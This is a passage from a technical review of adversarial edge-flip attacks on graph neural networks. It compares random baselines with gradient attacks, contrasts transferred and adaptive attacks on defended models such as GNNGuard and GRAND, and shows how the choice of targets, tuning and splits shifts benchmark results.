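With one edge, the standard deviation of L1D-RND's success rate is larger than its mean. Suppose the attack misled 69% of the targets in 36% of the runs and none in the others. The mean would then be 25% and the standard deviation 33%, which matches the result on Squirrel. Misleading 60% of the targets in 36% of the runs would match the result on Chameleon. Few individual runs may therefore have had a success rate near Squirrel's average of 24.9%.

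The deviation of 33 points likely comes from the random draw that L1D-RND uses to decide whether to add or remove an edge. A page on Squirrel has 83 links on average, so removing one should change little, whereas adding a link to a hub can change more. If each of the 50 targets had its own draw, a run's rate would vary by only about 7 points by chance, so the larger deviation suggests that the targets in a run shared one draw. Ngo and colleagues used fixed random seeds, which could have this effect, but they do not discuss the deviation, so this explanation is a guess.

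With two or more edges, L1D-RND did at least as well as PGD on both graphs. With three edges on Squirrel, it had the highest rate of the seven attacks, though its lead over PR-BCD was well within the spread between runs. On Chameleon, it was the strongest attack in 7 of the 15 combinations of victim and budget, four on GIN and three on GraphSAGE. Against GIN with two edges, it reached 56.0%, compared with 46.4% for FGA and 41.7% for PGD.

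Nettack was the best attack on the homophilous graphs but almost always failed on the heterophilous ones. On Squirrel, it misled the GCN on 1.9% of targets with one edge and 2.1% with five. A researcher who tested only Nettack would have concluded that the GCN was nearly invulnerable. The random baseline would have exposed this error, as Ngo and colleagues intended.

The ranks in Ngo and colleagues' result tables average about 1.9 for FGA, 2.9 for PR-BCD, 3.1 for L1D-RND and 7.0 for Nettack across both graphs, all victims, and both evasion and poisoning. Their discussion gives L1D-RND a better average of 2.33, which would place it second.

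It is unclear how much of this is due to heterophily. PR-BCD misled the GCN on about 70% of Squirrel's targets with a single edge, and four more edges added only 3 percentage points. The high rate is surprising because one new link among 83 has little influence in a standard GCN. But the tuning decided how the victims aggregate their neighbours. If it chose sum aggregation on Squirrel and Chameleon, that would explain both the high rates and the success of a rule that favours hubs. The duplicated pages in both graphs may also have contributed.

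### Where the surrogate and the victim differ

Every attack uses the same surrogate for all victims, so the benchmark shows what happens when the gradient comes from a different kind of model than the victim. The clearest case is Cora with two edges per target.

| Victim | L1D-RND | PGD | PR-BCD | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 22.5% | 48.0% | 53.9% | 49.6% |
| GIN | 37.1% | 36.3% | 40.5% | 45.2% |
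| GraphSAGE | 34.0% | 33.5% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| PNA | 41.6% | 40.3% | 43.1% | 49.9% |

PGD misled more than twice as many targets as the baseline against the GCN. Against the other three models, the baseline beat PGD by about a point, and PR-BCD's lead shrank to between 1.5 and 3.5 points. Results varied by about 7 to 15 points between runs, so the attacks are practically tied on these three models.

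The tie has two causes. When the victim was not a GCN, PGD lost 8 to 15 points and the L1D-RND baseline gained 11 to 19. PGD lost ground because a flip that harms the surrogate may do little to a model that combines neighbours differently. L1D-RND's edits do not depend on the victim, so the non-GCN models must be more sensitive to them. Hubs may explain this for GIN and PNA, which can sum over neighbours.

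Nettack lost much less effectiveness than PGD, and on PNA it lost none. Its surrogate is also a GCN, so a mismatched surrogate does not necessarily reduce a gradient-based or score-based attack to the level of a random rule. Nettack scores whole flips on a linear model, while PGD and PR-BCD search over fractional flips. Whole flips may transfer better, but the benchmark does not isolate this from other differences between the attacks.

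The L1D-RND baseline achieved its best results on homophilous graphs against PNA. With one edge, it was the strongest of the seven attacks on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. On Cora it misled PNA on 33.2% of the targets, compared with 31.7% for SGA, the next-best attack, and 26.8% for both PGD and PR-BCD. On Citeseer it misled PNA on 39.3%, compared with 32.8% for Nettack and 28.5% for PGD. The deviations for L1D-RND were 9 points on Cora and 12 on Citeseer, so its leads over the next-best attacks are uncertain.

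The baseline's wins also disappeared as the budget grew. On Cora, Nettack was ahead from the second edge. With four edges on Citeseer, it misled PNA on 68.4% of the targets, against 52.1% for the baseline, and with three edges on PubMed the figures were 46.8% and 19.2%. In the poisoning version on PubMed, L1D-RND got weaker with more edges, misleading PNA on 39.3% of the targets with one edge and 23.5% with five. This can happen because L1D-RND never checks its edits, and a later edge can link the target to its own class and repair the earlier damage.

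GraphSAGE on PubMed shows a milder form of the same problem. The baseline's evasion rate rose from 10.0% with one edge to 18.0% with two, then fell to 13.3% with five. Loss-guided attacks can also misjudge an edge, but Nettack's evasion rate on this model rose with nearly every additional edge.

### ogbn-arxiv

On ogbn-arxiv, only L1D-RND, PR-BCD and SGA finished all their tests within the time limit, and they did so only on GCN and GraphSAGE. PGD and FGA ran out of memory because they store the full adjacency matrix. Ngo and colleagues used a single split for this dataset, so each rate is based on 150 attacks instead of 750.

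| Victim | Edges | L1D-RND | PR-BCD | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1 | 16.0% | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| GCN | 3 | 36.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |
| GCN | 5 | 36.7% | 39.3% | 58.7% |
| GraphSAGE | 1 | 16.7% | 20.7% | 40.7% |
| GraphSAGE | 3 | 33.3% | 22.0% | 63.3% |
| GraphSAGE | 5 | 34.7% | 28.0% | 71.3% |

At budgets of three or more edges, the baseline came within 3 points of PR-BCD on the GCN. On GraphSAGE, it beat PR-BCD at every budget of two or more edges, by up to 11 points. This is another case where gradients from a GCN transferred badly. But SGA, whose simplified surrogate also differs from GraphSAGE, did roughly twice as much damage as either attack.

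A tie between a heuristic and a gradient attack does not show that a model is robust. If SGA had also failed to run, the table would have contained only L1D-RND and PR-BCD, and a model that one of them misled on 34.7% of its targets might have looked fairly robust. SGA's flips misled it on 71.3%. For a single node on this graph, SGA's search near the target seems to have worked much better than PR-BCD's random blocks, although the surrogates also differ.

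### Baselines in the Graph Robustness Benchmark

The 2021 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues includes seven edge-and-feature attacks: DICE, a random attack, FGA, PGD, FLIP, NEA and STACK. FLIP is another simple rule, which ranks the nodes by degree and flips edges from low-degree nodes to high-degree ones. NEA was designed for an older method of representing nodes as vectors. STACK optimises its flips on a generic graph filter, so it needs neither the victim nor a trained surrogate.

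In this benchmark, the victim model trains without seeing the test nodes. The attacker knows the whole graph and the labels of all nodes except the test nodes, but does not know the victim model. DICE's rule depends on node classes, so the attacker cannot apply it exactly to edges at the test nodes and would have to predict their classes first.

The benchmark's PGD attack also differs from that of Xu and colleagues. The benchmark's version first changes edges at random, then uses gradients to optimise the features of the target nodes. Comparing it with DICE would not show whether gradients find better edges, since both choose edges at random.

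Zheng and colleagues also tested attacks that add new nodes to the graph, and a random baseline was nearly as effective as two gradient-based attacks. On a network of 659,574 papers, an undefended GAT had an accuracy of 68.0% before any attack. Adding nodes with random features and links lowered it to 66.2%. PGD and the simpler gradient method FGSM optimised the new nodes' features on a surrogate model, and both lowered accuracy to about 66.1%.

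The optimised features therefore lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point more than random ones. TDGIA, an attack designed for adding nodes, lowered it to 56.6% on average, although its result varied by almost 7 points between repetitions. As on ogbn-arxiv, a random attack matched some of the gradient attacks, and all of them did less than half the damage of a better attack.

### Running times

L1D-RND is by far the fastest attack in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives the seconds each attack needed to flip one edge at each of 50 targets.

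| Attack | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 0.17 | 1.8 |
| FGA | 0.36 | 13.7 |
| GOttack | 8.1 | 154 |
| SGA | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| Nettack | 19.7 | 424 |
| PGD | 111 | 4,115 |
| PR-BCD | 159 | 174 |

In their discussion, Ngo and colleagues report that L1D-RND took 16.90 to 19.23 seconds, but these are SGA's times on Cora. The L1D-RND baseline took 0.17 to 0.92 seconds on Cora, depending on the budget.

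The times seem to exclude surrogate training. In a separate breakdown on Cora, training FGA's surrogate took 0.73 seconds, twice FGA's total time in the table. Tuning takes longer, since Ngo and colleagues tried 243 configurations of the GCN surrogate on each split. An attacker needs to train and tune the surrogate only once for each graph, so this adds little time per target when there are thousands of targets, but a lot when there is only one. L1D-RND requires neither step.

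PGD is a poor choice for judging how much time a gradient attack needs. On Cora, FGA took about a fifth of a second longer than the baseline and misled the GCN on 27.9% of the targets, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. PGD took 300 times as long as FGA and raised the success rate by another 1.5 percentage points. On PubMed, FGA was 300 times faster than PGD and slightly stronger. With a budget of one edge, flips cannot interact, so PGD's long search can improve little on FGA's result.

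In the runtime breakdown for ogbn-arxiv, L1D-RND took about 0.13 seconds, SGA 4.4 (including its surrogate), PR-BCD 21 and Nettack 1,269. SGA, a gradient attack, was again far stronger than the L1D-RND rule.

DICE is just as quick in global attacks. In the poisoning experiment with 5% of the edges, it took 3 seconds on Cora, while Meta-Self took 210 and EpoAtk 1,057. On Polblogs, DICE took one second and lowered the GCN's accuracy more than Meta-Train, which took 367 seconds. GraD took 385 seconds and lowered the accuracy by almost 10 points more than DICE.

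## Results on defended models and what adaptive attacks add

Most attacks in the 2026 benchmark were weaker when the victim was not a GCN like their surrogate. A defended model differs from the surrogate because it may delete suspicious edges, train on randomly damaged data, or give outlying neighbours little weight. A transfer attack tests these defences only against edge flips that the attacker chose for the surrogate. An adaptive attack targets the defended model itself, and several defences that look strong against transferred flips offer almost no protection against it.

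### How the defences work

GCN-Jaccard deletes every edge whose two nodes have a Jaccard similarity at or below a threshold, then gives the remaining graph to an ordinary GCN. It does this because early attacks mostly linked dissimilar nodes. In a citation graph, the Jaccard similarity of two papers is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in at least one of them. Two papers with 20 words each and 2 in common score 2/38, or about 0.05.

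GNNGuard filters edges inside the model, separately in each layer. It computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of two linked nodes, drops the edge if the similarity is below 0.1, and otherwise weights the edge by that similarity. It also carries over part of the previous layer's edge weights so the graph does not change abruptly between layers.

GRAND changes the training. It erases all the features of randomly chosen nodes, giving a damaged matrix $\hat X$, and then spreads the remaining features through the graph:

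$$\bar X = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \hat A^k \hat X.$$

A small network that does not use the graph's edges classifies each row of $\bar X$. Training repeats this with several random erasures and penalises the model when its predictions disagree, so the model learns not to depend on any one neighbour. But GRAND has no rule against bad edges, so an added edge enters $\hat A$ and all its powers.

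RUNG uses robust aggregation, which limits how far unusual neighbours can move a node's representation. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, give an edge the weight

$$w = \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac1y - \frac1\gamma\Big),$$

where y is the distance between the two nodes' degree-scaled representations and γ is a cut-off. The neighbour's influence is roughly the weight times the distance, or $1 - y/\gamma$. With γ = 2, a neighbour at distance 0.5 has an influence of 0.75, one at distance 1 has 0.5, and one at distance 2 or more has none. In a GCN, influence grows with distance. In Soft Median and similar defences it is about the same for all neighbours, so every added edge does some damage and the damage accumulates.

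### Transferred attacks against defended models

The table gives the misclassification rate on Cora after two flips per target in the evasion experiments of Ngo and colleagues.

| Victim | L1D-RND | PGD | PR-BCD | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 22.5% | 48.0% | 53.9% | 49.6% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 18.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% | 37.9% |
| GNNGuard | 9.7% | 11.3% | 13.3% | 13.1% |
| GRAND | 63.5% | 17.7% | 21.7% | 30.0% |

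GRAND was less robust than the undefended GCN in this test, but only the results for L1D-RND, the random baseline that favours hubs, showed this. L1D-RND misled GRAND on 63.5% of the targets, almost three times its rate on the GCN and more than the 53.9% achieved by the best attack on the GCN. Tested against PGD alone, GRAND would have looked like a strong defence, since it cut PGD's success rate from 48.0% to 17.7%.

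L1D-RND was the strongest attack in 26 of the 30 evasion and poisoning settings on GRAND. These included 13 of the 15 evasion settings; Nettack was strongest in the other two, on PubMed with four and five flips. Across three defences, three homophilous graphs and five budgets, L1D-RND was strongest in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. If GRAND is one of those three defences, it accounts for 13 of those 19 evasion settings, and L1D-RND was strongest in 6 of the 30 evasion settings on the other two.

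L1D-RND came last of the seven attacks on both GCN-Jaccard and ElasticGNN, which limit the influence of outlying neighbours. With five flips on Cora, it misled GCN-Jaccard on 30.8% of the targets, while FGA misled it on 56.3%. But L1D-RND had the second-best average rank on GARNET, which rebuilds the graph from its main structural patterns.

GNNGuard largely resisted all seven attacks. Evasion attacks that flipped one edge misled it on an average of 5.0% of targets across the three homophilous graphs. With five flips, the average over evasion and poisoning was only 17.6%. The differences between attacks were too small to rank them reliably. On PubMed with one flip, for example, L1D-RND had the highest success rate, 6.5%, and PGD had 2.5%, but the rate for L1D-RND varied by 4.6 points between runs.

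### A zero that says little

On Chameleon, no attack changed any of GNNGuard's predictions at any budget, because the model had pruned every edge. Ngo and colleagues attack only nodes that the victim classifies correctly beforehand, so the misclassification rate had to be zero. A network that never had access to the edges would also score zero, as would a model that assigned every node to the same class.

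The drawback of pruning is lower clean accuracy. On the version of Chameleon with duplicated pages, the links raise a GCN's accuracy by about 17 points. GNNGuard may have lost that much for its perfect score, although much of the gain comes from the duplicates. An attacker could also still change the features.

RUNG's results call for the same caution, because it too can give an edge zero weight. One-edge evasion attacks against it succeeded on at most 2.7% of the targets on Squirrel and 2.3% on Chameleon. Accuracy on all test nodes after the attack would be a fairer measure, because it falls when a defence discards useful links.

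### Why a random rule can win

One explanation for the success of L1D-RND is that gradient attacks transfer poorly. The gradient of a GCN shows which flips hurt a GCN, but a defended model may have different weak points. Ngo and colleagues offer another explanation, that defences often assume an attacker who optimises, so their designers may not have planned for simple, varied changes.

The results across defences are mostly consistent with attacks transferring poorly to models unlike their surrogate. GCN-Jaccard filters the graph and then applies a GCN, and transferred attacks remained much stronger than the random rule against it. GRAND and GARNET process the graph very differently from a GCN, and most transferred attacks were weaker than the random rule against them. Poor transfer does not explain why Nettack was the strongest attack on GARNET, even though its surrogate was a plain GCN,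 or why the random rule was the weakest on ElasticGNN, which also differs from a GCN.

Simplicity alone cannot explain the results on GRAND, where L1D-RND beat fully random flips by 13.4 points on average. Something about the flips it chooses must matter, perhaps its preference for hubs. GRAND averages features over up to eight steps in the benchmark's configurations, which could spread the effect of one hub link, though the benchmark does not test this.

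The most direct way to distinguish between the explanations is to give an attack the defended model's own gradient, which should make the attack much stronger if poor transfer is the problem. Ngo and colleagues tried this with PR-BCD and report only marginal differences between the adaptive and non-adaptive versions, which at first sight is evidence against the poor-transfer explanation.

That evidence is limited, however, because the comparison used 1,500 of the benchmark's 98,960 test runs, and Ngo and colleagues explicitly leave out attacks designed to get around a defence's core mechanism. Running PR-BCD on a defended model is not an adequate test if the defence makes the gradient useless. If the small difference also held on GRAND, PR-BCD, with full access to the model, would have misled it on about a fifth of Cora's targets with two flips, while a rule with no access misled it on 63.5%.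 That would probably mean PR-BCD had failed.

### Building an attack for each defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost none of 49 published defences had faced an adaptive attack. They chose seven that covered the main types and designed attacks for each. The table lists the obstacles to a gradient attack and how the team dealt with them. RGCN represents each node as a probability distribution, and ProGNN learns a cleaned-up graph during training.

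| Defence | Obstacle | Change to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | None for PGD, since the gradient is zero for edges that the filter deletes | Gradient-free attacks skip those edges |
| RGCN | None at test time | Direct gradient attack |
| GNNGuard | Division by tiny numbers; a hard cut-off that blocks gradients | Raise a numerical threshold from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²; place the cut-off so that gradients reach every pair |
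| SVD-GCN | Unstable derivatives | Replace the defence's filter with fixed weights |
| Soft-Median-GDC | No gradient for most missing edges | Drop the edge cut-off, measure distances to all nodes, start from an attack on a GCN |
| ProGNN | Flips work for only one random seed | Use several models trained with different seeds |
| GRAND | Random erasures make poisoning gradients noisy | Fix the seed, start from an attack on ProGNN |

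These changes apply only during the search. The final test runs the resulting flips against the complete defence, so a simplification can weaken the attack but cannot invalidate its result.

SVD-GCN needed the most insight. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the links, because Nettack's flips mostly affect the weak ones. The approximation's derivative is extremely sensitive to small changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore left the approximation of the clean graph alone and estimated how much of each flip would survive the filter:

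$$\text{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac12 (P_{ii} + P_{jj}).$$

LRA is the low-rank approximation, δA contains the flips, and P projects onto the patterns that the filter keeps. If two nodes have diagonal entries of 0.9 and 0.3 in P, an edge between them counts at 0.6 of its full strength. An edge between two nodes with entries of 0.05 almost vanishes. The strongest attacks on SVD-GCN connected nodes with very many neighbours, so a rule that prefers such nodes might also do well, but the 2026 benchmark doesn't include SVD-GCN.

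A first working attack took about half an hour for GCN-Jaccard and three days for SVD-GCN.

### What the adaptive attacks found

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their tests on Citeseer and a graph they call Cora ML, which has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges and looks like the largest connected part of Cora rather than the larger Cora ML network. In their main comparison, global evasion attacks could flip 5% of the edges, or 253 on this graph. Poisoning attacks had half that budget, and an attack on one node could change as many edges as the node had. For the non-adaptive attacks, they used flips computed on an undefended GCN, taking the strongest result from several methods when the attack was global.

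"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" measures robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For global attacks, it counts only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the links, because below that accuracy it would be better to discard the graph. Adaptive attacks reduced these scores by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about level with it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their designers had reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora ML.

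SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24% with a budget of 2% of the edges, about 101 flips. In one of the two global settings, it fell to 9% at the main budget, worse than random guessing among seven classes.

Hou and colleagues ran adaptive PGD against most of the same defences and report numerical results. Their graph has the same name and is split in the same proportions. The table shows accuracy, so higher numbers mean a more robust model. In the single-node column, the attack can make as many flips as the target has edges. The last row shows a network that ignores links.

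| Model | Clean | Global, 5% | Global, 20% | Single node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 2.7% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 83.7% | 73.9% | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| RGCN | 85.7% | 75.0% | 59.8% | 6.0% |
| GNNGuard | 83.1% | 74.6% | 63.1% | 14.0% |
| GRAND | 86.1% | 76.2% | 61.6% | 7.3% |
| ProGNN | 85.6% | 76.5% | 63.0% | 4.0% |
| Soft Median | 85.0% | 78.6% | 69.5% | 46.7% |
| RUNG | 84.6% | 78.9% | 71.8% | 70.7% |
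| No links | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 72.6% |

At a global budget of 5%, five of the seven defences were within 1.5 points of the undefended GCN, some above it and some below. Soft Median and RUNG were over 3 points better than the GCN, and their lead grew with the budget. But in the single-node attacks, even RUNG did slightly worse than the network that doesn't use links, which edge attacks can't affect.

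GRAND's results are the best evidence that relying on transferred attacks was the benchmark's main problem. With five flips, transferred PGD misled GRAND on only 29.3% of Cora's targets. When PGD used GRAND's own gradient and had as many flips as the target had edges, GRAND classified only 7.3% of the targets correctly. The two experiments chose their targets differently, and five flips is a small budget for the benchmark's highly connected nodes, but a gap this large means that GRAND has serious weaknesses that attacks can find using its own gradient.

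Adaptive attacks also reversed the ranking of two defences, GNNGuard and RUNG. Under the benchmark's one-edge evasion attacks on Cora, GNNGuard had an average misclassification rate of 7.4%, compared with 18.6% for RUNG. Under adaptive single-node attacks, GNNGuard kept 14.0% accuracy, while RUNG kept 70.7%.

### How both studies can be right

Ngo and colleagues tested attacks transferred from a GCN surrogate, where the attacker had no knowledge of the defence. Defences helped a good deal in this setting, lowering Nettack's average evasion rate on the homophilous graphs from 49.1% to 32.2%. Mujkanovic and colleagues searched for the most damaging attack within the budget, given complete knowledge of the model, and found that most of the protection disappeared.

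The successful attacks on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features, which the similarity filter lets through, and deleted more edges than attacks on most other models. Nothing in a GCN's gradient would favour such flips. When Mujkanovic and colleagues transferred their strongest global flips on Cora ML between models, the attack designed for the victim model was the most effective in 15 of 16 cases.

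*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* provides its altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences. A model that fails on any of them is not robust, but one that passes on all of them may still be fragile. SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the collection had not included the graphs altered specifically to attack it.

The same happened on a large graph, ogbn-arxiv, where Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a defence that deletes edges between nodes with low cosine similarity. The defence offered some protection against a transferred attack, but did slightly worse than a plain GCN when PR-BCD attacked it directly. They used a single random seed, but the result shows that the small difference between adaptive and non-adaptive PR-BCD in the 2026 benchmark does not hold for every defence.

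Hou and colleagues followed this approach when they introduced RUNG. They attacked it directly with PGD and with attacks transferred from every other model in the comparison, and all the transferred attacks were weaker. They left ElasticGNN out of the adaptive comparison because it was unclear how to attack it, and tested it only with transferred attacks in a preliminary study. The evidence for its apparent robustness is therefore weaker than for the models they attacked directly.

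### When a direct attack loses to a random rule

If an attack uses the defended model's gradient but does less damage than a random rule with the same targets and budget, the attack is faulty, because it could have made the same flips and had far more information. Its failure is not evidence that the defence works, and the random rule's damage is a better estimate of the defence's weakness.

A flat gradient is a common cause of failed attacks. In GNNGuard's second layer, the similarity between two nodes depends on their neighbours. An edge with a similarity of 0.08 falls below the 0.1 cut-off, and if the cut-off also blocks the gradient, PGD gets no signal to raise that edge's value. But flipping a different edge might lift the similarity above 0.1 and make the first edge harmful. Tiny denominators, random components, a poor starting point, or a loss that wastes flips on already misclassified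 nodes can also mislead the search. The same problem appeared earlier in image classification. Mujkanovic and colleagues recall a study in which seven of nine defences relied on gradients that misled attackers.

This diagnosis applies only to direct attacks, because a transferred attack can lose to a random rule even if its search is sound, when the surrogate is a poor match for the victim. Small differences between attacks also prove little. On GNNGuard, the attacks in the benchmark often differed by two or three points, while their rates varied by four to six points between runs.

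For a single target, the gradient-free greedy search of Mujkanovic and colleagues is a stronger check than a random rule, and flat gradients don't affect it. They found it the best single-node attack overall, though PGD and Nettack sometimes beat it. The genetic algorithm EvA can serve as a similar check for global attacks.

An attack that beats a random rule can still be weak. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran several attacks at each budget and kept the most damaging result. Adding a rule such as L1D-RND to that set takes a few seconds and cannot make the worst-case estimate less accurate.

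## How the test protocol changes the verdict

The same attack with the same budget on Cora can have very different success rates depending on how researchers choose target nodes, tune the victim model, split the data and limit the edits. Some of these choices raise or lower every attack's success rate alike. Others help heuristics more than gradient attacks, or the reverse, and can change which looks better.

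### Which nodes to attack

Most studies of targeted attacks select nodes the way the Nettack experiments did, taking 40 that the model classifies correctly: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 at random. Citation graphs consist mostly of papers with few links, so this method rarely selects a well-connected node. Ngo and colleagues attack 50 nodes. They keep the two margin groups, cut the random group to ten, and add the ten nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest.

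Attack success fell by an average of 9.8 percentage points under the new selection (about 7 points on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15 on PubMed). The drop was much larger for gradient attacks than for the random baseline, L1D-RND. The table shows the misclassification rate of a GCN after one edge flip at test time. The first figure in each pair is the benchmark's result plus the published difference.

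| Graph | L1D-RND, 40 → 50 targets | PGD, 40 → 50 targets | PR-BCD, 40 → 50 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 16.5% → 13.2% | 41.0% → 29.3% | 43.0% → 32.1% |
| Citeseer | 20.3% → 15.2% | 44.0% → 25.5% | 47.0% → 34.5% |
| PubMed | 16.0% → 10.9% | 56.8% → 34.1% | 52.5% → 29.6% |

PGD's lead over the baseline shrinks from 24 points to 10 on Citeseer and from 41 to 23 on PubMed. The old selection therefore made gradient attacks look stronger, in absolute terms and relative to a simple rule.

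The main reason is the effect of degree. Averaged over Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD and over four undefended models, the misclassification rates under test-time attacks were:

| Links of the target | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88% | 84% | 65% | 58% | 50% | 31% | 47% | 6% |
| Citeseer | 84% | 83% | 60% | 51% | 26% | 35% | 19% | 0% |

The decline is uneven, with Cora's rate rising again at 12 links, where the standard deviation is 41 points, probably because few papers have that many links. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general trend for a one-layer GCN on a homophilous graph. If every added edge carries equally harmful information, a target with fewer links is easier to attack because each neighbour has more weight. Under the same assumption, a new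 neighbour with few links does more harm than a hub, which is the opposite of the preference built into L1D-RND.

But hubs alone can't explain the drop on PubMed. PGD misled about 22.7 of the 40 targets in an average run, but only 17.1 of the 50. The 50-node selection replaces ten random nodes with ten hubs and the ten nodes with the fewest links. Even if PGD had misled all ten of the replaced nodes, it could have misled at most about four of the 20 new ones. Unless the two experiments differed in some other way, PGD must also have failed on most of the least-connected nodes, although Ngo and colleagues describe such nodes as the most vulnerable.

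The new selection also doesn't represent typical nodes. Ten hubs make up a fifth of the targets but less than 0.4% of Cora's papers. An average over hand-picked groups depends on how many nodes the researcher puts in each, and only the random group can be used to estimate what share of all nodes an attacker could cause the model to misclassify. Reporting a separate rate for each group avoids this problem.

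### Tuning the victim

Many attack papers train their victim models with fixed settings, such as two layers and a standard learning rate. Someone who deploys a model would normally try many settings and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. Ngo and colleagues compared the two approaches and reported that tuning changed attack success by between −16.4 and +19.1 percentage points, with an average absolute change of 5.2. Their full table contains slightly larger shifts, from −18.5 to +20.8.

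The effect on the comparison between PGD and the random baseline was dramatic. These are the misclassification rates on Cora after two edge flips, again with the first figure calculated from the published differences:

| Victim | L1D-RND, fixed → tuned | PGD, fixed → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 19.7% → 22.5% | 36.5% → 48.0% |
| GIN | 45.0% → 37.1% | 32.8% → 36.3% |
| GraphSAGE | 39.6% → 34.0% | 31.4% → 33.5% |
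| PNA | 48.7% → 41.6% | 29.8% → 40.3% |

With fixed settings, the random baseline appears far better than PGD, beating it by 8 to 19 points on the three models that differ from PGD's surrogate. Tuning the settings reduces this lead to about a point, which is well within the noise.

Across the three citation graphs, tuning lowered the baseline's success on GIN and GraphSAGE by 9.2 points on average and its rank among the seven attacks by 2.7 places. This may be because linking to hubs does the most damage when a model sums over neighbours, and tuning could have replaced sums with averages or maxima. PGD may also have gained because Ngo and colleagues tuned the surrogates too, which could have given it better gradients.

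Tuning doesn't consistently make models more or less robust. On Cora and Citeseer, tuned models were generally more vulnerable to the optimised attacks. For SGA's poisoning attack on GIN, vulnerability rose by an average of 15.3 points across the two graphs. On PubMed, tuned GraphSAGE models were harder to attack, and Nettack's success with five test-time flips fell by 18 points. Tuning is guided by clean accuracy, which is a poor indicator of robustness, so there is no reason to expect its effect to be consistent.

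### Splits and starting weights

The division into training, validation and test nodes is another source of variation. If an attack's true success rate is 30%, an estimate from a single split with 40 targets has a standard error of about 7 points from chance alone. Ngo and colleagues average over 15 runs, but if the success rate has a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, which is typical of their results, the average has a standard error of at least 2.6 points. Differences of one or two points between attacks therefore mean little even in the largest benchmark.

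The original papers on these attacks often use less rigorous protocols. According to Ngo and colleagues, the Nettack paper averages over five splits but omits standard deviations, the PR-BCD paper uses three splits but does not tune the models for each, and the GOttack paper does not repeat its experiments over different splits. The PGD paper reports averages and standard deviations over five splits but does not publish the splits. Studies also differ in how many labelled nodes they train on. Training on 10% of Cora uses 271 labelled nodes, almost twice the usual 140.

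Even with a fixed split, the random starting weights and the length of training can affect robustness. Ennadir and colleagues derived an upper bound on how far an attack on the node features can move the output of a GCN with T layers:

$$\gamma = \varepsilon \prod_{i=1}^{T}\Big(2^t\,\|W_0^{(i)}\| + 2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\Big)\sum_u \hat w_u .$$

Here ε is the attack budget, t the number of training epochs, $W_0^{(i)}$ the starting weights of layer i, $W_*^{(i)}$ the weights that training converges to, and $\hat w_u$ the total weight of the walks of length T − 1 from node u. Smaller starting weights and shorter training give a smaller bound. The bound for edge attacks grows even faster with the weights, because the altered edges enter the computation at every layer.

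After 200 epochs, $2^t$ is about $10^{60}$, so the bound is useless as a number. Ennadir and colleagues note that $(1+\eta L)^t$ can replace $2^t$, where η is the learning rate and L measures how quickly the gradient of the training loss can change. With η = 0.01 and L = 1, that factor is about 7.3 after 200 epochs, which is far better but still loose. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that a model is more robust. Their experiments provide stronger evidence, with gaps of up to 50% between starting schemes under attack.

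Ngo and colleagues did not tune the weight initialization scheme because it would have taken too much computation. They used Glorot initialization for the GCN and Kaiming initialization for GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA. Part of any difference in robustness between the GCN and the other three could therefore come from the initial weights instead of the architecture.

### True or predicted labels

Studies differ in whether they give the attacker the true classes of the test nodes or only a model's predictions. For attacks on a single target node, this choice often makes no difference, because benchmarks usually attack only nodes that the model classifies correctly, and for those the true and predicted classes are the same.

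DICE also needs the class of the node at the other end of an added edge, but mispredicting that class rarely weakens the attack. Suppose a graph has seven classes of equal size and a model labels 82% of the nodes correctly, with its errors spread evenly. Only 3% of the nodes that it assigns to a class other than the target's would share the target's class, so about 97% of the edges that DICE adds using predicted labels would still connect different classes.

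The choice between true and predicted labels matters more for global gradient attacks. With true labels, a loss such as the tanh margin largely ignores nodes that the model already misclassifies. With the model's own predictions as labels, every node counts as correct at the start, so the attack can use edge flips on nodes that were already misclassified. On Cora, where a GCN misclassifies about 18% of the test papers, some of those flips might correct the prediction. A fair comparison requires DICE and PGD to use the same labels.

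### When the model has already seen the test graph

Gosch and colleagues showed that in the transductive setting, where training already includes the test nodes' features and links, a model can be perfectly robust to test-time attacks without learning anything about robustness. A defence can store the clean graph during training, then ignore the graph it receives at test time and run the GNN on the stored copy. Its predictions never change, whatever the attacker's budget, and it loses no clean accuracy.

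The trick is also an optimal answer to the problem that adversarial training sets. Adversarial training alters the graph at every step with an attack on the current model and then updates the weights on the altered graph. Its goal for the test nodes is

$$\min_\theta \;\max_{\tilde A}\; \sum_{i \in \text{test}} \mathbf 1\big[f_\theta(\tilde A, X)_i \ne y_i\big],$$

the smallest number of errors under the worst permitted attack. If a model already makes as few errors as possible on the clean graph, adding the stored copy keeps the number of errors there under every attack, and no model can do better.

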